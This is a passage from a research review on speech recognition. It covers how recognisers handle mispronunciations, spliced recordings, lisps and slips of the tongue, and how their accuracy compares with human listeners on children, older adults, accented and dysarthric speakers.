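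The choice of substitute phonemes affects how hard the test is. *Towards Accurate Phonetic Error Detection Through Phoneme Similarity Modeling* (2025) describes training data made with a different synthesiser and a list of paired phonemes that includes /m/ with /s/. Those two sounds are so unlike that a system could detect the swap and still miss a subtler error such as a lisp.

Another approach doesn't control which phonemes change. The method in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) blends the synthesiser's internal encoding of a sentence with noise and searches for versions that cause errors, such as transcribing "Turn on the light" as "Turn on the night". This could find failures that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show which change in the sound caused them.

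Synthesisers also don't always produce the phonemes they are given. Shi and colleagues had trained annotators review every recording in two independent rounds and discarded any that didn't match the intended phonemes. They also recorded three adults with phonetics training reading 396 words with scripted errors. One of the other two checked each speaker's recordings, and the speaker repeated any word that was wrong. People acting out errors move naturally from one sound to the next, though a deliberate lisp may be clearer than a real one.

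The remaining method is to cut a phoneme or syllable out of one recording and join it to another. *Correcting Mispronunciations in Speech using Spectrogram Inpainting* (2022) compared joined recordings with ones in which a neural network had generated the new phoneme. Online listeners chose between the intended word, a word differing by one phoneme, an unrelated word and "none of the above". They picked the intended word for 83.7% of the joined recordings, 76.4% of the generated ones and 96.0% of words that had only been through the final audio-processing step.

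The results behind these averages varied widely between phonemes. For /s/, joining gave 95.7% and generation 64.6%, but for /w/ joining gave only 74.6%. A researcher therefore needs to check each phoneme separately, ideally with single words, so that listeners can't work out the answer from the sentence. If a fifth of listeners hear an intended "thick" as "sick", a recogniser that writes "sick" hasn't necessarily corrected anything.

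### What a splice leaves behind

Cutting and joining syllables can create conflicting cues to a consonant, which psychologists use deliberately in experiments. Because of coarticulation, the formants at the end of a vowel depend on the consonant that follows. If the first part of "jog" is joined to the final burst of "job", the end of the vowel indicates /g/ but the burst indicates /b/.

Marslen-Wilson and Warren used such conflicts in 1994 to study how people recognise words. McQueen, Norris and Cutler (1999), in *Lexical Influence in Phonetic Decision Making*, set out the three versions of each word:

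| First part | Final consonant | Cues at the end of the vowel |
|---|---|---|
| From another recording of "job" | /b/ from "job" | Agree with the final /b/ |
| From the real word "jog" | /b/ from "job" | Point to /g/ |
| From the nonword "jod" | /b/ from "job" | Point to /d/ |

The version made from two recordings of "job" is the control. It also contains a join, so any extra difficulty with the other versions must come from their conflicting cues. Listeners took longer to accept either mismatched version as a word than to accept the control, but it made no difference whether the misleading part came from a real word. McQueen and colleagues replicated this result.

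In *Subcategorical mismatches and the time course of lexical access* (2001), Dahan, Magnuson and colleagues suspected that a real word did interfere, but too briefly to affect a button press. They tracked the eye movements of 30 students who heard instructions such as "now the net" while looking at four pictures. Each student heard 15 critical words, and the first part of each came from the same word, another real word such as "neck", or a nonword such as "nep".

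The students were slower to look at the net when the first part of the spoken word came from "neck" than when it came from "nep". The delay appeared even when no picture of a neck was on the screen. Dahan and colleagues concluded that "neck" had briefly competed with "net" until the final /t/ identified the word.

This conclusion depends on the leftover cues being equally strong in "neck" and "nep". To check, Dahan and colleagues played only the vowels to 12 other listeners, who chose between two possible next consonants. Guessing would give 50% correct. The listeners were right 69% of the time for vowels from words like "neck" and 71% for vowels from nonwords like "nep". A vowel alone therefore carries quite a lot of information about the next consonant, and the two sets were well matched.

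The same procedure would suit recognisers. A researcher who splices "sisters" from "crisis" and "waters" would also need a control spliced from two normal recordings of "sisters", because otherwise the join itself could cause an error. Instead of tracking eye movements, the researcher could compare the recogniser's probabilities for "net" and "neck". Nobody appears to have published such a test on current recognisers. Noever and McKee's auditory Turing test included spliced clips but no control splice.

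### Missing and mispronounced sounds

Listeners can fill in a sound that isn't there. Richard Warren reported in 1970 that listeners did not notice that anything was missing when he replaced a short piece of speech with a cough. *On the Use/Misuse of the Term 'Phoneme'* (2019) describes the removed sound as restored in the listener's mind. McQueen and colleagues note that people restore missing phonemes more often in words than in nonwords, so the effect depends partly on vocabulary.

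A lisped phoneme is harder to recover than one replaced by a cough. The cough gives no evidence about which phoneme is missing, so the listener can fill it in from context. A lisped /s/ sounds like /θ/, so the listener has to discount what they heard to recover "sick" rather than "thick".

A wrong sound matters less when it is similar to the right one. McQueen and colleagues describe an experiment by Connine and others (1997) in which people listened for /t/ in nonwords. They responded faster to "gabinet", where the /g/ is very close to the /k/ of "cabinet", than to "mabinet", and slowest to "shuffinet". Presumably "gabinet" brought "cabinet" to mind, so listeners expected the final /t/. Because /s/ and /θ/ are also similar, a lisped word should still suggest the intended one fairly strongly.

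### Slips of the tongue

The closest large test of recognisers uses accidental speech errors. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (Alderete, Hui and Mohan, 2025) tested WhisperX, a transcription program built on Whisper, on podcasts containing 5,300 slips of the tongue. Linguists had already labelled what each speaker said and what they meant to say. In some slips the speaker changed a sound, and in others they said the wrong word, such as "username" for "password".

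| | Wrote the intended word | Wrote what the speaker said | Wrote something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound errors | 81% | 2% | 17% |
| Word errors | 43% | 31% | 26% |

WhisperX handled 81% of the sound errors correctly for someone who wants a readable transcript, but preserved 2% for someone studying the errors. Alderete and colleagues add the two figures and report 83% accuracy, which is reasonable as a general measure but hides the large gap between the two.

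The 81% probably overstates how often the model repaired a damaged word from context. Many speakers corrected themselves, as in "Rekar— Regarding". A transcript that drops the fragment and keeps "Regarding" would count as having the intended word, even though the speaker made the repair. The intended word did appear more often when speakers corrected their sound errors. Alderete and colleagues also sorted the outcomes with a program that was right in 85% of the cases they checked. Without full transcripts, they could not measure how often WhisperX made mistakes on ordinary words.

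These are one-off slips, surrounded by normal speech from the same person. A speaker with a lisp replaces /s/ nearly everywhere, so the neighbouring words are altered as well. Very few studies test current recognisers on a consistent substitution like this, and there seems to be no published test that measures word errors as /θ/ replaces more and more of a speaker's /s/ sounds. *KidSpeak* (2025) describes a similar case, a four-year-old boy who said "da" for "ga". A version of Whisper trained to write phonemes detected the difference between his speech before and after therapy, but one child is too small a sample to show how reliably it can do this.

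Recognisers rarely transcribe a wrong sound as it was spoken, partly because their training discourages it. Ordinary transcripts contain the intended words in standard spelling. Even systems that output phonemes mostly learn from dictionary pronunciations, which a program derives from the written text. *HuPER* (Guo, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "last Sunday", which people often say without the /t/. The dictionary version includes the /t/, so the model learns to write a sound that isn't in the recording.

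Guo and colleagues trained a phoneme recogniser on a small collection of speech labelled by people, then used a second model to correct dictionary pronunciations towards what speakers had said. They measured the phonetic feature error rate (PFER), a version of the phoneme error rate that gives less weight to confusions between similar sounds. The resulting system, HuPER, averaged 8.8% on five English collections with 100 hours of training speech, while the best of seven existing systems averaged 15.8% with 5,300 hours.

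### Reporting the sound that was made

Shi and colleagues released PEDBench in autumn 2026 to test whether models can report mispronunciations. They evaluated 13 models: eight phoneme recognisers, Microsoft's Azure pronunciation service and four speech-language models. Each model had to transcribe the phonemes in a recording without being given the intended words.

Take "sick" pronounced as "thick". If the model writes /θ/, it gets credit. If it writes /s/, it has missed the error. If it writes /f/, it has noticed something wrong but named the wrong sound, and gets no credit. Writing /g/ for the correctly pronounced /k/ is a false rejection. From these outcomes,

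recall = errors reported with the right sound / all errors the speaker made

precision = errors reported with the right sound / all phonemes the model marked as wrong

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives F1 as a percentage. Each model score is the highest among the 13 models before Shi and colleagues trained some of them further.

| Recordings | Number | Best model | Human annotators |
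|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC: sentences read by 24 non-native adults | 3,599 | 31.9 | 42.3 |
| CMU Kids: sentences read by 76 children | 5,180 | 54.6 | 66.2 |
| Single words and a few sentences from 147 bilingual children | 334 | 59.5 | – |
| Words with errors scripted for three adults | 1,188 | 76.2 | – |
| Synthetic words | 361 | 74.3 | – |

For the human scores, phonetically trained annotators relabelled 100 random recordings from each of the two public collections. Their labels were compared with the original ones, so the scores measure agreement between people. On L2-ARCTIC, they accepted as correct 49% of the phonemes that the original annotators had marked as mispronounced. When trained people disagree this often about the labels, a model could hardly score much higher than they do. The best models reached about three-quarters of the human score on L2-ARCTIC and four-fifths on CMU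 Kids.

Some sounds lie between two phonemes, and Shi and colleagues give the example of /s/ and /θ/ in children's speech. Two annotators independently labeled 3,574 utterances from the new child recordings, and Shi and colleagues kept only the 334 in which both marked an error and agreed on every phoneme. The models' low scores on this set are therefore less likely to be due to wrong labels. The three new sets have no human scores, however, so the size of the gap between people and machines is unknown.

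A low overall error rate can conceal failure at this task. On L2-ARCTIC, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash had the lowest PFER of any model, at 9.6%, yet for 72% of mispronounced phonemes it wrote the dictionary phoneme instead of the one spoken. Most phonemes in the collection are correct, so a model that always writes the dictionary form will score well. PEDBench runs on software from PRiSM, another 2026 benchmark for phoneme transcription. Shi and colleagues report that, in PRiSM's tests, speech-language models had competitive PFERs on public collections but were behind specialised recognisers. Given the Gemini result, such a ranking is weak evidence of how well a model transcribes lisps.

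HuPER has the opposite tendency. On the synthetic words, it reported the right sound for 89% of the errors, more than any other model without further training, but it also rejected 16% of the correct phonemes, compared with 6% for Azure. Training on the sounds people actually make seems to have made it more likely to report sounds that differ from the dictionary pronunciation, sometimes wrongly.

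Shi and colleagues also trained the speech-language model Qwen2.5-Omni to write phonemes, using a standard collection of American sentences labeled with phonemes. Its F1 on the acted words rose from 49.9 to 78.1. Because the training changed only small matrices in the language model and not the speech encoder, the encoder's output must already have contained much of the information needed to tell the sounds apart. Adding 396 synthetic mispronunciations to the training raised the score to 90.1, but these had the same words and errors as the acted set, so this gain may not extend to new words and errors.

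### Context or length

Each planted error in the synthetic recordings appears in a single word, in a sentence and in a longer passage. Gemini reported 71.7% of the errors with the right sound in single words, 23.9% in sentences and 15.6% in passages. ZIPA-CTC, a phoneme recogniser without a language model, rose from 78.7% in single words to 81.5% in sentences and 84.7% in passages.

Gemini may have relied on the surrounding words and written the expected phoneme instead of the one in the recording, or it may be worse at writing out long strings of phonemes. F1 can't distinguish these explanations, because it falls with length for every model. The published figures imply that a passage has about 105 correctly pronounced phonemes for each planted error. ZIPA-CTC rejected 9.4% of the correct ones, which is about ten false alarms per error, so its F1 dropped from 66.7 to 14.2 even though it found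 more of the errors.

False rejections are more informative. If length made Gemini less accurate in general, it should also have made more mistakes on correct phonemes. Across whole recordings, its false rejection rate barely moved, from 8.4% in words to 9.1% in sentences and 9.5% in passages. Shi and colleagues also scored the target word alone, which compares the same word in all three settings:

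| | Errors reported correctly (%): word | Sentence | Passage | Correct phonemes rejected (%): word | Sentence | Passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIPA-CTC | 78.7 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 11.2 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Azure | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.6 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 65.9 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 20.5 |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 49.4 | 14.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 71.7 | 23.9 | 15.6 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
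| Audio Flamingo 3 | 79.3 | 48.7 | 25.8 | 25.2 | 65.3 | 93.8 |

Within the target word, Gemini became more accurate on the correct phonemes as it missed more of the errors. This is consistent with Gemini increasingly writing the dictionary pronunciation of words it had identified. The precision figures support this explanation, implying that Gemini wrote the dictionary phoneme for about a fifth of the planted errors in single words and about four-fifths in passages. OpenAI's GPT-Audio-1.5 changed in the same direction, but less.

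Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from Nvidia, fits the other explanation. It found fewer errors in longer recordings and also rejected nearly all the correct phonemes, so its transcription had broken down. Even its 25.8% in passages may be too high, because some of the planted errors are dropped consonants and the scoring counts an empty answer as correctly reporting a dropped sound.

ZIPA-CTC's results also rule out the possibility that the synthesiser pronounced the errors less clearly in running speech. Qwen2.5-Omni's results show that a speech-language model can still pick up the errors when it has more context.

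Why Gemini did so is less clear. Its encoder may have lost the sound, or the model may have kept it and written a standard pronunciation anyway. The prompt asked for a transcription in phonetic symbols and did not mention mispronunciations, so a model might reasonably have given the standard dictionary form. In a separate test on the acted words, Shi and colleagues gave the models the intended word and told them not to correct the speaker. Gemini's F1 rose from 71.7 to 82.2, while GPT-Audio's fell by 24 points. Knowing the word therefore doesn't always make a model miss the error, at least when the prompt tells it not to correct the speaker.

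One further experiment could put the target word in a list of unrelated words as long as the passage, which would keep the length but remove most of the context. Another could repeat the passages with a prompt that asks for errors, which would test whether Gemini had merely misunderstood the task.

### Sound changes that follow a rule

Some replaced phonemes are a normal part of fluent speech. English speakers often close their lips early before a /p/ or /b/, so "clean pan" comes out as "cleam pan", a change linguists call place assimilation. Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson found in 1996 that people recognised "wicked" faster from "wickeb prank" than from "wickeb game". A /d/ can turn into a /b/ this way before the /p/ of "prank", but not before the /g/ of "game".

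Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, tested whether wav2vec 2.0 also takes the next sound into account. They used recordings from an earlier study with 26 American listeners. The speaker had deliberately said "cleam" instead of "clean" before "pan", where the change is natural, and before "spoon", where it is not. There were 48 sentences of each kind.

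The model wrote the original consonant more often where the change was natural. It also wrote the original in 40% of the unnatural cases, perhaps because altered forms such as "cleam" aren't words. Memorised word pairs can't fully explain the results. The model wrote "mad brother" for "mab brother", although "mad brother" never occurred in its transcribed training speech. It wrote "greak match" in two of three sentences, although "great match" occurred 43 times in that training speech.

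The speech recognizer restored the consonant more often than the human listeners did, but the listeners had a different task. They heard "clean" by itself and then had to say whether the same word occurred in the sentence, which would draw their attention to the changed sound.

In the next experiment, both possible words were real. A speaker said "a quick rum picks you up", where "rum" could also be "run", pronounced with an /m/ because of the following /p/. The model now usually wrote "rum", and the next sound made much less difference. Adding an earlier sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity did not help. The average probability of the intended consonant was 0.14 with that sentence and 0.17 without it. When Gaskell and Marslen-Wilson gave 83 British listeners this kind of context, the listeners did consider "run" if the next sound allowed it.

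Pouw and colleagues also briefly tested Whisper, whose decoder acts as a language model. It restored more consonants overall, but the earlier sentence still had no effect. Gemini behaved differently in PEDBench, but Pouw and colleagues tested older and smaller systems, and "rum" is an acceptable word in its sentence, while most planted errors are not.

They then trained a simple classifier on the output of each of wav2vec 2.0's 12 transformer layers to tell /n/ from /m/. When the model wrote "clean", the classifiers favoured /m/ for the altered sound in the earlier layers and /n/ only in the final layers. When it wrote "cleam", they favoured /m/ in every layer.

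A classifier can find information that the model doesn't use, so Pouw and colleagues also intervened directly. The model had turned "thim packet" into "thin packet" but left "thim leaflet" as it was. They ran it on "thim leaflet" again and, in one early layer at a time, replaced part of its internal activity with the activity from "thim packet". Replacing only the activity for the first sound of "leaflet" changed the output from "thim" to "thin". Replacing the activity for the whole word had no greater effect, so the model was relying on the /p/ and not on the word "packet". Other examples showed a similar pattern in the feed-forward parts of the network, but the attention parts involved varied between examples.

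A lisp follows no such rule, since for most speakers no neighbouring sound turns /s/ into /θ/. To correct for it, a model like wav2vec 2.0 would have to rely on learned word patterns. These results suggest it would recover "sisters" from "thithterth" more often than "sick" from "thick", because "thick" is already a word. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### When the wrong word fits

A recogniser's mistakes can also indicate whether it relied more on the sound or on the sentence context. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, examined the errors that CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, made when transcribing about five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. It made 1,341 errors, amounting to about 10% of the transcripts. In 59% of them, it replaced one word or phrase with another.

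Harrington and colleagues judged each replacement by hand. They rated 63.7% as similar in sound to what the speaker said and another 4.8% as identical, such as "seek" for "Sikh". Fewer, 50.6%, made sense in context. Replacements that didn't sound similar were often more grammatical or predictable than the original words, such as "for several kids" instead of "for disabled kids".

The most troublesome replacements, 26.5% of cases, sounded like what was said and made sense but changed the meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". A person checking the transcript could easily miss these. Harrington and colleagues made their reference transcript by correcting the recogniser's output, and they report that some errors got past their first rounds of review, so the true share may be higher.

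An analysis of errors leaves out the cases in which a recogniser used the rest of the sentence to turn an unclear sound into the right word, because the transcript is then correct. The York figures therefore show what kinds of mistake remained, but not how often CrisperWhisper relied on context. They do suggest that it usually outputs words even when the sound is unclear. It produced words for 57 of the 69 stretches of speech that Harrington and colleagues could not make out.

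## Accented, young, old and dysarthric speakers

Children have higher voices than adults, hesitate more and pronounce words less consistently. Researchers cannot change one of these features alone in a real child, so tests on real speakers isolate causes less well than tests on edited recordings, but they include difficulties that artificial speech can miss. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared recordings of English-speaking children with synthetic child voices saying the same words. Whisper Large v3 had a WER of 3.7% on the synthetic voices and 21.7% on the real children. The synthesiser had imitated children's pitch but not their hesitations or unsteady articulation.

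Human listeners sometimes lose their advantage over speech recognisers with accented, young, old or dysarthric speakers. In several recent comparisons, recognisers did as well as listeners or better, especially when the listeners did not know the speaker and the recogniser had trained on that speaker's voice.

### Dutch children, older adults and Flemish speakers

*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared native Dutch listeners with several recognisers on speech from children, older adults and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of northern Belgium. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners and sometimes better. Google Telephony, which is designed for phone calls, was the most accurate recogniser.

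Huisman had already compared people and recognisers on child speech in a bachelor's thesis. For *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech* (2026), she took 40 clips from JASMIN, a Dutch speech collection, of children aged 7 to 11 talking to a machine. Twenty native speakers, half of them parents or carers, heard each clip once and typed the words. The second recogniser was a Conformer, a transformer with added convolutional layers, trained on about 690 hours of spoken Dutch.

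| | WER |
|---|---|
| Parents and carers | 18.0% |
| Other listeners | 17.2% |
| Google Telephony | 12.8% |
| Conformer | 18.5% |

Neither recogniser differed significantly from the listeners, but 40 clips are too few to show that they performed equally well. Averaged over clips, Google Telephony's WER was 3.2 points lower than the listeners'. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points lower to 2 points higher.

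Two clips of one nine-year-old had a large influence on the result. The listeners' WER was 81% on one and 56% on the other. Without these clips, their average WER per clip would fall from 17.0% to 14.3%, a change almost as large as Google Telephony's lead.

The number of replays may matter even more. In a pilot, one person had a WER of 20.4% after hearing each clip once, and 13.7% when they repeated the test with up to three plays per clip. Some of the improvement must have come from having heard the sentences before, but allowing more replays might have removed the gap.

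Listeners may have understood some of the words they were marked wrong on. One child said "me vader me broer en me moeder" ("me dad, me brother and me mum"), using an informal word for "my". Huisman had asked people to write exactly what they heard, so anyone who changed each "me" to the standard "mijn" would have had a WER of 43% despite understanding everything. The listeners averaged 36% on this clip.

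The listeners also left out many more words than either system, while the Conformer made more substitutions and insertions. Huisman suggests that people leave a gap when they are unsure, whereas most recognisers output a best guess. One transcript can therefore be more useful than another with the same WER, because a reader may notice a gap more easily than a plausible wrong word.

The clips were probably easier than typical child speech. Huisman rejected any that were hard to hear or contained anything other than real Dutch words and fillers such as "uh", and JASMIN has no children under seven. In the later study, Huisman and colleagues also ran the recognisers on the full JASMIN test sets and found that the choice of clips affected their conclusions about people and machines.

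Recognisers used to do much worse on accented, young, old and dysarthric speakers. *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021) reports WERs of 42 to 44% for Dutch children talking to a machine and 65% for Flemish children. For reading aloud, the WER ranged from 17% to 36% across regions for older Dutch adults, but only from 33% to 38% for children. This suggests that the older speakers had stronger regional accents than the children.

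Much of the difficulty seems to come from a lack of suitable training speech. Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on groups of speakers from the JASMIN collection in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*. This cut its WER by 81% for native Dutch children and 65% for native older people. Some of that gain may come from Whisper learning the collection's topics and transcription style.

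### Severe dysarthria

Severe dysarthria can make speech almost unintelligible to a stranger. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested listeners and recognisers on read and spontaneous speech from one severely dysarthric speaker. Listeners had an average WER above 70%, as did Whisper large-v3, Google's Chirp 3 and Meta's Omnilingual. Recognisers fine-tuned on the speaker's recordings did better than the listeners, but their WER was still above 23%.

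*Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned recogniser both with people who knew the speaker and with strangers. The speaker was a Czech teenager with a permanent opening in the windpipe and severe dysarthria after a spinal injury. Whisper large-v3 recognised none of the speaker's words correctly.

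Nadrchal and colleagues trained a much smaller version of Whisper on ordinary Czech, then on recordings altered to resemble the teenager's voice, and finally on about 27 hours of the teenager's own speech. They compared it with people on 25 clips of one to three words, using the character error rate:

| | CER |
|---|---|
| Eight people who did not know the speaker | 118.2% |
| Four of the speaker's assistants, on average | 70.8% |
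| Personalised recogniser | 56.5% |
| Best of the four assistants | 42.3% |

The recogniser was significantly better than three of the assistants, who averaged about 80%, and significantly worse than the fourth. The fourth was one of the researchers, who had helped prepare the recordings and so knew what the teenager was likely to say. Unlike the others, this researcher was also used to understanding the teenager from sound alone.

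The recogniser had some of the same advantages, because its software favoured words from a Czech dictionary and from the training sessions. In a larger test, removing this guidance raised its average character error rate from 51% to 64%.

In everyday life, the assistants can watch the teenager's lips and ask them to repeat themselves. The test allowed neither, so it doesn't show that the recogniser would understand more than an assistant in the same room. The recogniser can still be useful when no assistant is there. The teenager said it understood them most of the time but, like most people, had trouble with the names of rockets and space shuttles.

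*Tailored automatic speech recognition in global aphasia with dysarthria* (Mulfari, Cardile and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger advantage for the machine. The speaker was a 34-year-old Italian woman whose stroke had caused both dysarthria and aphasia, an impairment of language itself. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise 13 command words, using recordings of her and 69 other people with dysarthria. It correctly identified the word in 680 of 936 test clips (72.7%), while 12 rehabilitation professionals who knew her averaged 56.8%.

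However, the network had to choose among only 13 words, whereas the listeners could give any answer and did not have the list. They recognised "ok" every time, but "su" (up) only 25% of the time and "apri" (open) 17%. A list would probably have helped them with short words like these, much as answer options helped Lepori and Firestone's listeners understand garbled commands.

The network and the professionals were also tested on different sets of clips. The network's accuracy ranged from 54.6% when the woman named a picture to 84.1% when she repeated a word after a synthetic voice. Each professional heard only 26 clips, and Mulfari and colleagues did not record which ones. If a larger share of those clips came from picture naming, the professionals had a harder test than the network. The best listener still got 73.1% right, about the same as the network.

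### How the choice of listeners changes the winner

On the Czech clips, the same recogniser did 62 points better than strangers but 14 points worse than the best listener. A researcher who tested only strangers would have concluded that the machine was far better than people. Strangers' scores are therefore a poor estimate of the best people can do, particularly when the recogniser has been trained on the speaker.

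Experience with a speaker seems to help listeners most when they hear that same person again. In Huisman's test, parents were no better than other listeners at understanding unfamiliar children, but Huisman cites earlier work in which parents transcribed their own child's speech better than anyone else did. This fits the evidence that listeners often retune their phoneme boundaries for one speaker and don't apply the change to others.

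The parents may also have been less careful, since they finished in under 18 minutes on average while the other group took 24. Some parents had adult children, and some of the other listeners may have spoken with children often, which would also have hidden a benefit of experience.

The choice of human listeners depends on how people will use the recogniser. For a communication aid, the user's family and carers are a useful comparison because they already interpret for the user. For a telephone helpline, strangers are more appropriate because the staff don't know the callers.

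Listeners also differ in hearing. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, played Arabic sentences in aircraft boarding noise to three groups of people and ran two recognisers on the same recordings. When the noise was 10 decibels stronger than the speech, the percentages of words correct were:

| | Words correct |
|---|---|
| Ten blind listeners | 85% |
| Twenty sighted listeners with normal hearing | 60% |
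| Whisper | 55% |
| TurboScribe, a commercial transcription service | 50% |
| Ten listeners with hearing loss, without their hearing aids | 25% |

Whisper's score could therefore count as better or worse than human, depending on the group. These figures are approximate because Aldholmi's separate scores for commands and questions don't average to the overall ones. Sighted listeners most often left words out, while Whisper more often substituted or added them, similar to what Huisman found with Dutch.

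### Accents in noise and in context

Large recognisers had started to beat human listeners in noise before these studies. Aldholmi summarises a 2024 experiment by Patman and Chodroff in which Whisper large-v3 outperformed native English listeners in most kinds of noise but only matched them in recorded pub noise. Aldholmi also describes an experiment on second-language English speech in steady noise. Only one of the four recognisers, a large Whisper model, matched or beat people, and only when the noise was fairly weak.

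This might mean that Whisper performs worse, relative to people, when speech is both accented and noisy than when it is only noisy. But the two experiments used different recordings and listeners, so a direct test would need the same sentences spoken by native and non-native speakers at the same noise levels.

*Whisper automatic speech recognition and humans are similarly sensitive to accents* compares Whisper with 75 people on 300 English sentences from ten US-accented and ten Spanish-accented speakers. The last word was easy to guess from context in some sentences, such as "The farmer milked the cows", and harder to guess in others. The accent affected Whisper and people similarly, but they used the context differently.

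### Groups that recognisers understand less well

A recogniser that matches human listeners on average may still work badly for some groups of speakers. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard US or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average word error rate (WER).

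The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented speakers reading *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, which covers accents of the British Isles, it widened again with the newest systems.

A new system could also be much worse than an older one for a particular group. On one dataset, the WER for English speakers whose first language was Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the version of Whisper released before it. Metzger and colleagues blame the way developers test their systems. Only 12 of 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports considered different accents, so a large drop in accuracy for one accent could easily go unnoticed.

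Their method compares the standard accent with the worst-recognised one, which makes the gap larger than it would be for a typical accent. With only 16 systems, the correlation between release date and gap has to be at least about 0.5 to be significant, so they could have missed a slow improvement. But *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, 2026) similarly found that companies' updates did not always make their systems more accurate or reduce differences between groups.

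*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected about ten hours of English speech from YouTube for each of several groups, favouring spontaneous conversation. The table gives the lowest WER any system achieved for each group, along with Whisper's.

| Speakers | Best system | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian accent | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Filipino accent | 10.8% | 13.7% |
| Singaporean accent | 12.4% | 14.0% |
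| Chinese accent | 13.0% | 17.3% |
| Japanese accent | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Scottish accent | 23.7% | 27.2% |
| Older adults | 13.5% | 16.7% |
| Children | 17.9% | 21.2% |

Scottish speakers had the highest error rates, so being a native speaker does not guarantee good recognition. The recordings may also differ in topic, sound quality and the number of people talking, any of which could contribute to the differences. Tu and colleagues did not include a matching set of adults with standard accents, so we can't calculate how many errors come from a speaker's age or accent. Error rates also depend on the system. On Indian English, Microsoft's Azure had a WER of 33.0%, almost five times that of the best system.

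On Tay and colleagues' benchmark, WildASR, the seven systems tested had WERs of only 0.2% to 2.9% on older adults' English. Whisper Large v3 had the lowest, but its WER was 16.7% on Tu and colleagues' older speakers, so neither figure can be generalized to all older people. One reason for the difference may be that WildASR counts anyone aged 50 or over as older, and many people of that age sound no different from younger adults.

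The two benchmarks' results agree better on children. In WildASR, the seven systems had WERs between 18.2% and 29.4% on English-speaking children, compared with 2.2% to 6.8% on accented adults. For Chinese children aged three to five, character error rates ranged from 23.4% to 65.1%. Prompt wording can affect these scores. When Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same instruction, its error rates had a standard deviation of 46 points on the Chinese children and at most 0.6 on the English recordings.

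They also asked people to review samples from the benchmark, report a human error rate of 4.7%, and conclude that the speech is mostly intelligible. But the 4.7% is an average over four languages and many types of recording, so it doesn't show how well people understood the children. Huisman's listeners had a WER of 17.6% on children older than those in the Chinese set. Comparing machines with the 4.7% average could therefore greatly overstate the gap between people and machines on child speech.

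Differences within a group can be as large as differences between groups. In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) looked again at the 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester whose transcription errors Harrington and colleagues had classified. CrisperWhisper's WER ranged from 3.1% to 32.4% across the men, but was between 6% and 8.5% for nine of them. Matthew, the man with the highest WER, accounted for 399 of the 1,341 errors. Without him, the average WER would fall from about 10% to about 8%.

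Wormald and Harrington looked for features of speech that could explain the differences, and found that no single one did:

- **Hesitation:** The man who hesitated most had an average number of errors, because he mostly said "uh" and "um", and CrisperWhisper transcribed 93% of these correctly across the group. Matthew more often repeated words or broke off partway through them. The system transcribed only 30% to 56% of such interruptions and repetitions correctly, but another man produced about as many as Matthew without a similarly high error rate.
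- **Speed:** Matthew spoke at 6.0 syllables per second. Nihal, the man with the fewest errors, was almost as fast at 5.7, but he articulated each sound clearly.
- **Articulation:** Matthew moved his tongue and lips less than most speakers do and held his tongue unusually far forward, so many sounds were weak or missing. One other man had the same habits, and his WER was more than 14%.

Matthew had all of these difficulties. Regional accent seemed more important for a third man, Jake. Like some Yorkshire speakers, he shortened "the" so much that "sit in the park" sounded like "sit in park".

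Group averages would have hidden most of this. CrisperWhisper did better on the nine men from Punjabi families than on the four from white British ones, but those four included Matthew, Jake and the other man with imprecise articulation. With so few speakers, the difference is weak evidence about either group. Wormald rated the men's articulation herself, and a second rater might have judged some of them differently.

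Wormald and Harrington think Matthew's speech is at the limit of what a recogniser can reasonably be expected to handle. Their transcript shows that people could make out much of what he said, but several analysts had corrected the transcript over repeated rounds. To find out whether a person would do better than CrisperWhisper at first hearing, researchers would need to play the recording to people who had never heard him.

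## Testing whether a recogniser adapts to a speaker

A listener who struggles with Matthew's first few sentences may follow him better five minutes later. A recogniser can improve in the same way only if processing his speech changes either its weights or its input. Developers have three methods of doing this:

| Method | What changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights, lastingly | Recordings of the speaker, usually with correct transcripts |
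| Test-time adaptation | Weights, often for one clip only | Untranscribed speech |
| In-context adaptation | Only the input | A few recordings, usually with correct transcripts |

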